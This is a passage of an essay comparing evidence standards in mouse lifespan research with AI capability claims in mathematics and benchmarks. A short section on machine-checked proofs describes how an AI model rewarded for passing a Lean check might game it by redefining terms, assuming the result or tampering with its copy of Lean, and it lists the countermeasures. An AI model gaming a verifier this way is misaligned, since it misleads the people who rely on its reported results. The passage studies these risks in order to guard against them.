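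A success rate also depends heavily on who chose the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI had tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems that outside mathematicians had chosen and already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at all ten, so readers could see the failures too. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five were probably correct, and that experts had found a mistake in one that OpenAI had been confident about. That 50% rate is far higher than the 9% on the October problems, but the October problems were still open. With only ten problems, the 50% rate also has a wide margin of error, from about 19% to 81%.

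### Are demonstrations worthless?

The day after the October release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that "we can tell almost nothing" from OpenAI's initial report. He complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or the model's design, training or failure rate, and said the system might have no ability outside mathematics. He was mostly right about the missing details, since OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. But readers know something about the failure rate, because there were 372 results from about 4,000 attempted problems.

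A general argument against demonstrations goes further than Marcus does:

1. The developer chooses which examples to show.
2. A system that rarely succeeds can produce the same examples as one that usually succeeds, if the developer makes enough attempts.
3. The examples therefore can't distinguish a good system from a poor one.
4. So they are not evidence of any capability.

The first three steps are sound if "good" means reliable. The conclusion doesn't follow, because those steps concern how often a system succeeds, while the conclusion concerns whether it can succeed at all. A developer can hide failures by selecting examples, but can't create a genuine success that way, because a system with no chance of doing something will produce no successes to choose from, even in a million attempts.

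The argument is stronger when luck can produce a success. If a guess has probability p of being right, the chance of at least one right guess in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that guesses on a question with four options will be right at least once in ten attempts about 94% of the time, so one correct answer doesn't show that the model knows the answer. But nobody can guess a correct 199-page proof about the zeta function. Other explanations for such a proof, such as human help or a solution in the training data, still need to be ruled out, but counting failures doesn't help with that.

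The same reasoning explains why testimonials are poor evidence in longevity science. Some people live to 100 without any supplement, so we learn almost nothing about a supplement from a 100-year-old who takes it. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, so even a single person living to 150 while taking a new drug would be remarkable. That case would prove that a person can live that long, but not that the drug was responsible.

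Whether a model can produce a result at all can matter more than how often it does. In mathematics, one counterexample is enough to refute a general statement, and Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. A low success rate is also tolerable when answers are easy to check. If a model succeeds on 2% of independent attempts, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success, which may be enough for a user who can recognize it. Repeated attempts help much less if the model keeps failing in the same way. Whether the results are useful is a separate question. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas would find some.

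Most buyers need to know how often a system gives correct answers. A hospital can't use a system that gives the right dose once in 50 attempts, even if that one answer is impressive.

Demonstrations of failure can mislead people in the same way. A screenshot of a chatbot getting a simple sum wrong proves only that the chatbot can make that mistake. A model that answers a million questions a day and gets 99.9% of them right will still produce 1,000 wrong answers every day for its critics to choose from.

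## Replication by independent groups

A second group that runs the same test sees its own failures as well as its successes, so it doesn't have to rely on what the first group chose to publish. But "replication" covers three checks, which catch different mistakes. A measured effect is d + a + e, where d is the true effect, a is any artifact and e is the chance error.

| Check | What changes | What a different answer could mean |
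|---|---|---|
| Reanalyzing the same data | Only the calculation | The first team made an error, or the conclusion depends on the statistical method |
| Repeating the study under the same conditions | e | The first result was luck, or the conditions were not really the same |
| Testing the claim under new conditions | e, often a, and perhaps d | The first result was luck or an artifact, or the effect is real but narrower than the claim |

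A result is most impressive when it replicates under new conditions, but a failed replication is hardest to interpret when the conditions have changed. If a drug lengthens life at one dose and fails at another, the first result may have been luck, or the second dose may have been a bad choice.

### How the ITP tests a drug

The Interventions Testing Program (ITP) builds repetition into the first experiment. Any scientist can propose a compound, but the program's laboratories run the experiment. The proposer recommends a dose and a starting age, helps analyze the data and becomes a co-author of the paper. In *NIA Intervention Testing Program (ITP) Announces Annual Call for Compounds to Test* (2026), the National Institute on Aging expected to accept about five compounds for the following year.

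Those laboratories are at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the University of Michigan and the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio. They test each compound at the same time, in both sexes, with the same procedures for breeding, feeding and housing. The mothers of the mice are a cross between two inbred strains, and the fathers are a cross between two others. The offspring all differ genetically, but the laboratories can breed the same mixture every year.

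*17‐a‐estradiol late in life extends lifespan in aging UM‐HET3 male mice* (Harrison, Strong and colleagues, 2021) reports that each site gave each drug to about 50 male and 45 female mice from the group that entered the program in 2016. About 100 untreated mice of each sex at each site served as controls for every drug tested that year. Austad and colleagues explain that the program uses enough mice to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan even if one site produces no data. With data from all three sites, the chance is about 93%.

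The main analysis always combines data from all three sites and compares treated mice with the controls at their own site. Requiring a significant result at every site would be much too strict. If a drug's true effect gives the combined test an 80% chance of a significant result, each site alone has only about a 37% chance, and all three would have significant results about 5% of the time. In *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone* (2025), Strong, Nelson and colleagues report that epicatechin, a compound in cocoa, lengthened median lifespan in males by about 5%. The effect was significant when the sites were combined but not at any single site.

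The program also measures how much of the drug is in the food. In *Astaxanthin and meclizine extend lifespan in UM-HET3 male mice* (2023), Harrison, Strong and colleagues found that the food contained only 35% of the intended amount of one drug, dimethyl fumarate. That drug had no effect, and without the measurement, readers would have thought the planned dose had been fairly tested.

The ITP publishes every lifespan result, including the failures. Its three sites are not fully independent, though, because they share a mouse stock, a set of procedures and most of their authors. An accident at one site will usually show up as a disagreement between sites, but a problem with the shared food recipe could affect all three. Even with shared procedures, the sites differ. *Genetically heterogeneous mice exhibit a female survival advantage* reports that how much longer females lived than males varied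 by site among 3,690 untreated mice.

### The program's record

The share of successes has stayed between roughly a fifth and a quarter. *Longer lifespan in male mice treated with a weakly estrogenic agonist* (Strong, Miller and colleagues, 2016) reports six successes among the 30 agents from the program's first 11 years. By 2025, 14 of 60 earlier agents had succeeded, as had three of the six new drugs in the 2021 cohort. *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* (Arends, Ashbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports success for about 25% of 62 drugs, with results up to the same cohort. The totals don't match exactly, probably because papers count combinations of drugs differently. Austad and colleagues give a lower figure, 15%, because they count only the first dose tried.

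These rates are for compounds that experts had picked as promising, so a random supplement would presumably do worse. Some of the successes may also be luck, because the program doesn't adjust its p-values for the number of tests. Testing 62 useless drugs in both sexes would produce about three false benefits, so chance could explain two or three of the 15 or so successes, but not all of them.

Repeat tests help identify which ones. The ITP first tested 17-α-estradiol, a weak form of estrogen, at a low dose. The combined gain in males was 12%, but most of it came from San Antonio, where males gained 28%, compared with 3% at each of the other sites. That could easily have been a local accident. When the program tripled the dose, males lived 19% longer, with significant gains at all three sites. In a test five years later, the mice started treatment at 16 months instead of 10, and the gain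 was again 19%. The median lifespans also nearly matched, at 925 days with the drug and 780 without in the earlier test, and 933 and 787 in the later one. Females did not benefit.

Rapamycin is the ITP's main success. *Rapamycin fed late in life extends lifespan in genetically heterogeneous mice* (2009) reports that in the first test, which began when the mice were 600 days old, the age by which 90% had died rose 14% in females and 9% in males. *Rapamycin-mediated lifespan increase in mice is dose and sex dependent* describes larger gains at higher doses, a pattern that rarely occurs by chance. At least twelve groups outside the ITP have also tested its effect on mouse lifespan, and *Bench to bedside* calls it the most reproducible compound of its kind. Those groups used different mice and different schedules, so the result doesn't depend on the ITP's choice of either.

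### Published benefits that did not reappear

Nicotinamide riboside is a popular supplement that raises levels of NAD+, the molecule targeted by the dog supplement LeapYears. An earlier study reported that mice lived about 5% longer when they started taking it in old age. In the ITP, median lifespan was 875 days for treated females and 874 for untreated females. The differences at individual sites were much larger. Treated females lived 10% longer than controls at the Jackson Laboratory but 7% less at Michigan, and both differences were statistically significant. A team working at only one of these sites could have concluded that the supplement lengthens life or that it shortens it, depending on the site.

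Treated males at San Antonio also died significantly earlier. Three significant results in six comparisons are more than chance usually produces, so something about the sites may have influenced the effect. Still, a benefit found in one well-run laboratory is a poor basis for advice to people when another finds harm.

The ITP's test of resveratrol is a convincing failure to replicate. *Rapamycin, but not resveratrol or simvastatin, extends life span* (Miller, Harrison and colleagues, 2011) tested two doses of resveratrol, one four times the other, and found no significant effect on survival in either sex. Rapamycin lengthened life in the same study, so the experiment could detect a drug that works. The result doesn't depend on the disputed fluorescent-tag assay, because the researchers recorded when the mice died.

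Metformin is a less clear case, although people often cite the ITP's result as a refutation. The original experiment found a gain of 5.8% in inbred males. In the ITP, males on metformin had a median lifespan 7% longer than the controls, a slightly larger gain than in the original, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.35). Females did not benefit. If the ITP has a 93% chance of detecting a 10% gain, it has only about a 54% chance of detecting a 6% gain. The ITP's result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from this dose, but it can't rule out a modest one like that found in the original experiment.

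### Eleven interventions without a success

In 2026 Korstanje, Strong and colleagues reported on seven drugs and one combination of two others, in a paper whose title begins *Astaxanthin, meclizine, mitoglitazone, pioglitazone*. Testing some of the drugs at more than one dose or starting age brought the total to eleven interventions. None lengthened life in either sex.

In their first ITP tests, three of these drugs had lengthened median lifespan in males: astaxanthin by 12%, mitoglitazone by 9% and meclizine by 8%. The new tests used other doses or later starting ages, and Korstanje and colleagues conclude that dose and timing are critical. They may be right, but the first results could also have been partly luck. The ITP retests drugs that did well, and such drugs will tend to do less well the second time because of regression to the mean. The program would have to repeat the original doses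 and starting ages to tell these explanations apart.

Before 2026, the ITP had retested six successful drugs at other doses or schedules, and all but aspirin lengthened life again. With the three new failures, the record is five out of nine. A single success in the ITP is much better evidence than one in most laboratories, but it is still provisional.

The paper also contains a false alarm. In the combined data, females on astaxanthin, pioglitazone or late-start mitoglitazone died significantly earlier than the controls, but the control females at the Jackson Laboratory had lived unusually long. In an invented example, untreated females live 880 days at two sites and 980 at the third, and treated females live 880 days everywhere. Averaging over the sites makes the drug seem to shorten life by 33 days, although it had no effect. Comparing mice within each site would correct for local conditions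 that lengthened every animal's life, but it doesn't help when only the controls live longer. Because every drug in a cohort shares the same controls, a control group that lives longer by chance can make several drugs look harmful at once.

When Korstanje and colleagues left out the Jackson Laboratory, the harm from astaxanthin disappeared, but the harm from the other two drugs remained. Leaving out a site after seeing its results is risky, because removing the longest-lived controls will make almost any drug look better, and an analysis with a third fewer mice is more likely to miss a real harm. Under the 900-day rule, long-lived controls would count in an experiment's favor. The case against mitoglitazone has some outside support, since females on it had also died slightly earlier in the 2021 cohort (p = 0.07). Mitoglitazone also acts on the body's response to insulin, as pioglitazone does.

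### A different statistical test

Researchers can reach different verdicts from the same deaths. The ITP has used the log-rank test since it began. At each age when a mouse dies, let n be the number of mice still alive in both groups, n₁ the number alive in the treated group, m the number of deaths at that age and m₁ the number of those deaths in the treated group. If the drug does nothing, the treated group should have about m × n₁/n of the deaths. The test adds up the differences between actual and expected deaths:

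Σ w × (m₁ − m × n₁/n)

It then compares the sum with its standard error. In the log-rank test, the weight w is 1, so all deaths count equally. In the Gehan test, w equals n, so a death when 400 mice are alive counts ten times as much as a death when 40 are alive. This makes the Gehan test more sensitive to early deaths.

Jiang, Gelfond and colleagues (2024) applied both tests to 132 comparisons from the ITP in *The Gehan test identifies life-extending compounds overlooked by the log-rank test*. Most verdicts stayed the same, but six comparisons became significant:

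| Drug and sex | Log-rank p-value | Gehan p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin, males | 0.35 | 0.0495 |
| Enalapril, males | 0.22 | 0.046 |
| Green tea extract, females | 0.37 | 0.034 |
| Caffeic acid phenethyl ester, females | 0.07 | 0.048 |
| 17-DMAG, males | 0.12 | 0.032 |
| 1,3-butanediol, males | 0.11 | 0.025 |

Other results no longer counted as successes: glycine in males, acarbose in females at two of its doses, and butanediol in females. Butanediol had worked only in females according to the log-rank test, but only in males according to the Gehan test.

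Jiang and colleagues had a good reason to try a test other than the log-rank test, which works best when a drug lowers the risk of death by the same proportion at every age. The benefits of metformin, enalapril and green tea extract instead faded as the mice grew old. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a second analysis will produce more false positives, but they argue that false negatives also do harm, because few researchers will pursue a drug after the ITP reports that it doesn't work.

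But the new successes are weak. All six p-values are between 0.02 and 0.05, and 132 comparisons of useless drugs would produce about three false benefits at that level. Being able to choose between two tests after seeing the data also gives a researcher two chances to find something. The program chose the log-rank test before seeing any results, so that test should decide the official verdict, and the Gehan results should be treated as reasons for new experiments. Enalapril looks like a reasonable candidate for these, since captopril, a similar blood pressure drug, later passed the log-rank test. Even if the metformin result is real, it suggests fewer deaths in middle age and little benefit afterwards, which is less than most people mean by slowing aging.

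Anyone can try a third test because the ITP's data from 2004 to 2024 are public. Pabis and colleagues used such data to study short-lived controls.

### Rechecking AI results

People who test AI models can run the same three checks much faster. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that one fault was in the grading, so Epoch could regrade its existing answers. The other was in the problem itself, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch gave the problem again to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier.

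The group that made the benchmark did both this reanalysis and the repeat. A disagreement between a model's developer and an outside tester is a more important case.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The next month, OpenAI announced its o3 model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that every model then available scored below 2%, and that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing power on each problem. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the score, because o3 had not yet been released to the public.

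OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch tested it within days, finding a score of about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, describes OpenAI's own figure as probably an upper bound, from a version with more computing power than the public one. The article doesn't accuse the company of lying, because OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score in December.

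The two tests differed in several ways:

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of o3 | Internal | Public |
| Questions | Probably the 180 in the November 2024 set | 290 in the February 2025 set |
| Computing power per question | Very high | Probably lower |
| Software around the model | OpenAI's own, possibly more powerful | Epoch's |
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |

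The scores were 15 points apart, and the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points with 180 and 290 questions, so chance can't explain the gap. The change of questions probably can't explain all of it either. If the larger set contained all 180 older questions, a model that solved 25% of those (45 questions) and failed every new one would still score 15.5%, not 10%. At least some of the gap must then come from the model version, the computing power or the software. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these causes, since that would require running the December version.

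Other results suggest that the test setup alone can change a model's score a great deal. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online post, reports that a smaller model, o3-mini, solved 20% of the problems when it had eight tries at each, and 32% when it could use Python. Epoch's result for o3-mini also differed from OpenAI's, and Epoch said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

Both scores may be correct. OpenAI's is evidence that some version of o3, with enough computing power, could solve a quarter of these problems, while Epoch's better reflects what customers got in April. Chen unfairly compared an internal model that had an exceptional computing budget with rivals' ordinary products. A fairer comparison would still have favored o3, whose 10% was about five times the best score he gave for its rivals.

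The episode was also a poor reason to dismiss AI's prospects in mathematics. After GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI counted how many of the 290 problems any model had solved in 127 runs with various models and settings. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports a total of 165, or 57%. No single model could score that highly in one run, but much more of the benchmark was within reach than o3's 10% suggested.

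### Who owned the questions

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for a set of about 50 for which it receives only the problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and didn't get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that the public learned of the funding only when OpenAI announced its record score.

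This arrangement meant that OpenAI could have trained o3 on the answers. Epoch's associate director wrote in a comment on the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept its word. The low score Epoch measured is mildly reassuring, though, because a model that had memorized most of the answers should have done much better than 10%, whoever ran the test.

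The 50 problems with hidden solutions offer a more direct check. If a model scored 25% on the rest and 10% on these, the 15-point difference would be a strong warning, even with a margin of error of about 10 points. A five-point difference would mean little with so few problems. The check is also weakened because a developer that can read the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them.

Epoch kept the right to test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the scores, and it used that right to publish a result that embarrassed its funder. The ITP similarly publishes failures even when the person who proposed the drug is a co-author. But Epoch can't share the commissioned problems without OpenAI's written permission. Another group that doubts Epoch's results therefore can't simply repeat the test, whereas any well-funded laboratory can buy rapamycin and feed it to mice.

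### Degrees of independence

Calling a test "independent" doesn't say which parts of it the developer controlled. Tests on Epoch's mathematics problems have followed several arrangements:

| Test | Who ran the model | Who graded the answers | Did the developer have the solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes |
| o3, April 2025 | Epoch | Epoch | Most of them |
| ChatGPT Agent, 16 runs | OpenAI | Epoch | Most of them |
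| Unsolved problems, 2026 | Epoch | A program, then mathematicians | No, nobody did |

Outside grading, as with ChatGPT Agent, protects against generous scoring, but a developer can still make extra runs and submit the best ones, so the grader also needs to know how many runs there were.

Developers can influence a test through access as well as money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has also funded Epoch's evaluations, doesn't need developers' money but does need their cooperation to test a model before release. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic likewise depended on access that the company controlled. ARC Prize has more control over its tests because it writes its own puzzles, keeps some of them private and runs the models itself. It could therefore publish GPT-6.2 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 alongside the perfect one.

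Testing a model can also make private questions less useful for later tests. Unless the developer lets outside testers run the model on their own computers, every question they ask goes to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions or train on them, but testers can't easily confirm that it complies. After the first use, they can therefore be less sure that the questions are still private.

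Developers also withdraw old models and change the software around current ones, sometimes without changing the product's name. A tester who gets a lower score six months later may not know whether the original score was wrong or the model has changed. Models that anyone can download don't have this problem, because researchers can keep an exact copy, but the strongest models usually can't be downloaded. By contrast, the ITP could return to 17-α-estradiol after five years and be confident that it was testing the same molecule.

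Epoch's newer benchmark avoids one of these obstacles by using problems that no mathematician has solved, so there are no solutions to leak. Epoch AI describes its method in *About FrontierMath* (2026). It tests the main models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google around the time of their release, and gives them web search, programming tools and a stated limit of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output per attempt. A program checks each proposed solution, and Epoch adds it to the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it. The weakness is that once someone publishes a solution, a later model may find it online, so Epoch needs a new unsolved problem as a replacement.

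## Where AI differs from aging research

The ITP could retest the same molecule after five years, but an AI model may change or become unavailable within months. That difference may or may not undermine the comparison between the two fields. Counting differences won't settle the question, because any two fields differ in many ways.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

The comparison between longevity science and AI is an argument from analogy. Longevity claims and AI capability claims both often rest on surrogate measures, small samples and selected results. These weaknesses have led people to believe false longevity claims, so they may also lead people to believe false AI claims.

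Arguments of this form can be terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example comparing swans with line segments. "Has the same color as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but the shared rules are irrelevant to grouping, so they give no reason to conclude that line segments of the same length do the same.

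In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions to exclude such arguments:

1. The two things share observable properties.
2. In the first thing, those properties are causally related to the further feature.
3. Nobody has shown that the second thing lacks the essential properties and causes at work in the first.

These conditions would also exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, and proposed an experiment to see whether metal points attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the 12 properties and the attraction. Hesse's third condition has a different problem, because a difference can be essential for one conclusion and irrelevant for another.

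Paul Bartha's more flexible account of analogical arguments has two conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature in the first case. This corresponds to the premise that longevity claims failed because of identifiable weaknesses. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the second case, with no critical difference that would break it. This corresponds to the premise that those weaknesses mislead for the same reasons in AI.

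Sampling error easily meets both conditions, because it is calculated the same way for mice and test questions. Differences between mouse and human biology don't meet them, because AI benchmarks don't involve biology. The philosopher John Norton argues that facts like these are all that can justify an analogy, and that no general scheme can certify one. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formula. If Norton is right, longevity research can suggest where to look for problems in AI tests, but the evidence has to come from AI. For example, the contaminated tasks in SWE-bench Verified are a problem regardless of what happened in sirtuin research.

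People draw two conclusions from longevity research. The first is that AI claims with the same weaknesses need the same checks. The second is a prediction that most exciting AI claims will turn out to be false, and it needs different support. Longevity claims failed partly because aging is biologically hard to slow, and the comparison gives no reason to think that AI systems are equally hard to improve.

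The prediction matters because the same test result means different things in different fields. Suppose a test has the same error rates as the supplement trials in the earlier example, supporting 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones:

| Share of tested claims that are true | Positive results that are correct | Negative results that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 98% |
| 60% | 96% | 76% |

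How much to trust a test result depends partly on how many of the claims being tested are true. In a hypothetical field where only 10% are true, a negative result is nearly always right and a positive one deserves suspicion, but if 60% are true, the negative results need rechecking. Nobody knows the true figure for AI, so habits of judgment learned in longevity research may not suit it.

### Speed

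AI tests are usually much faster than lifespan studies. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026, most of them from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the whole set cost roughly $20,000, a fraction of the price of a single lifespan study in mice.

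Attempts were so quick that the researchers could also repeat them to check how much luck was involved. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled one conjecture six times out of six and another four times out of four, but two others only once in three attempts.

Speed also makes some mistakes easier to repair. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the test software used an older model's prices, and the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost from the records and struck out a success that had cost $405. The repair was imperfect because the model had planned its work around the wrong budget. But when the ITP found that its mouse food contained only 35% of the intended dose of a drug, it could not calculate what the full dose would have done.

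AI systems can be tested quickly, so false claims about them are less likely to survive for decades, as some claims about sirtuins have. Speed doesn't weaken the premise that bad evidence misleads for the same reasons in both fields, because repeating a flawed test reproduces the flaw. Developers ran SWE-bench Verified many times after OpenAI introduced it in 2024, but OpenAI did not report its remaining broken tasks until 2026.

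Some AI claims are also slow to test. If a company claims that its model will make programmers more productive over a year, or keep patients healthier, testing the claim requires waiting to see whether they do become more productive or stay healthier.

### Machine-checked proofs

Some AI output can be checked without testing a sample. Lean, a program introduced in 2013, checks mathematical proofs written as computer code. Its kernel, a small core program, confirms that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this addresses a bottleneck in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

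An AI model that gets credit for passing such a check might look for a way around it. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used a stricter program, Comparator, which accepts a proof only under these conditions:

- It proves exactly the conjecture in the researchers' own copy, with every definition unchanged. Otherwise a model could redefine a term so that the conjecture became trivial.
- It uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This catches a model that simply assumes the result, or leaves a gap and marks it to be filled later.
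- The whole proof passes through the kernel again on a clean system, so tampering with the model's own copy of Lean achieves nothing.

GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures within the budget, proving one and disproving the other. The other four models settled none.

The claim that GPT-6 Astra settled two open conjectures can be evaluated without validating a surrogate measure or choosing the right comparison group. Longevity research has no similar claims, because no single case can prove that a drug lengthened someone's life. Claims like the one about GPT-6 Astra are an important group, and they weaken the premise that AI claims share the weaknesses of longevity claims.

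Even when each proof is certain, the success rate has sampling error. Two successes in 68 attempts is 3%, with a margin of error from about 0.4% to 10%. Failures are also less conclusive than successes, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument uses standard theorems that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

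The most famous machine-checked result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean code. He did not publish the written versions because they ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The developers of Lean and its library confirmed the proof the next day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) pairs their checks with four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier: whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. To answer the last question, the developers also ran the proof through several independently written checkers,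 according to the Chinese news report *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (科学网, 2026).

These checks establish that the theorem is true, but a capability claim also covers the conditions under which a system did the work. Torres cites an account of Alpöge guiding Claude for months. The proof therefore shows conclusively that an expert working with Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it is much weaker evidence that Claude could have done so alone. Adamczewski and Bloom's models worked without human help, so their two results are evidence of what AI can do alone, though on less famous problems.

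Most useful work can't be checked by a program. No program can confirm that a diagnosis is right or that a legal brief will persuade a judge, so claims about how well AI does such work still depend on samples, surrogate measures and human graders.

### Results that go out of date

The ITP found that resveratrol did not lengthen life in its mice at either of two doses. If that result is correct, it will still be correct in 2040 and still apply to anyone who buys resveratrol. A correct finding that GPT-4 fails at a task will also remain true of GPT-4, but people usually want to know what AI can do now, and that can change quickly, as scores on the Remote Labor Index have.

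Positive results last longer in AI than in aging research. Once a model has proved a theorem, AI's ability to prove it is established for good, and later models can usually do at least as much. In Bartha's terms, this is a critical difference for negative results. If a well-run experiment finds that a drug has no effect, that is a good reason to give up on the drug at that dose, but a model's failure on a well-run test is a much weaker reason to give up on AI for the task.

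*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined how far academic papers trail the technology they describe. It drew 112,303 candidate papers, dated from January 2022 to April 2026, from a large research index. A language model read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that tested named language models on applied tasks, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. For each paper, the study compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test. It measured the difference on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

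The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, and this gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a year. It was 3.52 among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model. Gringras and Salahshoor also treated unspecified mentions of "ChatGPT" as a version from June 2023, which makes some recent papers look more outdated than they probably were. The median stayed above zero under every assumption, so some lag is well established, but "about a generation behind" is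 probably too strong for a typical paper.

Many papers also left out how they had set up the model. Some models have a setting that lets them work through a problem at length before answering, which can greatly affect the results. Among papers that tested such models and had readable full text, only 21.2% disclosed whether the setting was on. Several small handicaps can compound. If nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of that performance is left.

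About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than the models tested. A doctor who reads that "language models fail at diagnosis" may not learn that the researchers tested a cheap model from two years earlier.

The audit doesn't support the suspicion that skeptical researchers test weak models. Papers with negative conclusions were no further behind than papers with positive ones (the difference was −0.29 points, with a confidence interval of −0.79 to 0.20). Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with better models, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change. The best model available is also not always the right comparison. For example, a hospital that uses an older, cheaper model needs a study of that model. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to repeat their analysis with affordable models, but they lacked the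 historical prices.

### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive falsely claimed that GPT-5 had solved open mathematics problems, but within months similar claims were true. Thomas Bloom, the co-author of *FrontierMath Erdős*, runs a website that lists Erdős's problems as open or solved. Two mathematicians used GPT-5 to search for solutions to these problems, and one of them, Mark Sellke of OpenAI, reported finding solutions to ten that were "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

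GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and, as The Decoder reports, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Weil treated a convenient marker, the label on a website, as if it were the thing that mattered, and nobody had checked how well the two matched. A longevity researcher would recognize this mistake, so the episode supports the premise that AI claims share the weaknesses of longevity claims. The narrower claim that forgotten solutions had been found would have been true and still interesting, since finding them is useful to mathematicians.

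Two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake that Christmas. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, they announced that a model had solved Problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. By January 4, 2026, they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution.

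Early successes like this one were easy to overrate. The mathematician Terence Tao cautioned, in comments reported by The Decoder, that Erdős's problems vary enormously in difficulty and that many of the easier ones had received little serious attention. A problem can stay open for 50 years because nobody tried to solve it. Counts of solved problems can also mislead. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its system had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements came from seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously solved four.

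The result OpenAI announced on May 20 was much harder to dismiss. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε above zero and arbitrarily large n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that Bloom was among those who publicly supported it. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that some of the experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample.

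People were right to reject Weil's claim in October, but anyone who took its failure as a sign that AI would not solve open problems soon was wrong within three months, and badly wrong by the time OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a year later. The later successes weaken the prediction that exciting AI claims will mostly fail, though they don't excuse Weil's original post, which he had no good evidence for. Longevity research has also had successes after failures, such as rapamycin in mice, but much more slowly.

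Mathematics may be an unusually favorable case for AI because proofs can be checked, the problems are clearly stated, and companies have worked hard on them. The record of AI claims in mathematics is a poor guide to how often claims about medicine or office work will come true.

### Tests that a model can recognize

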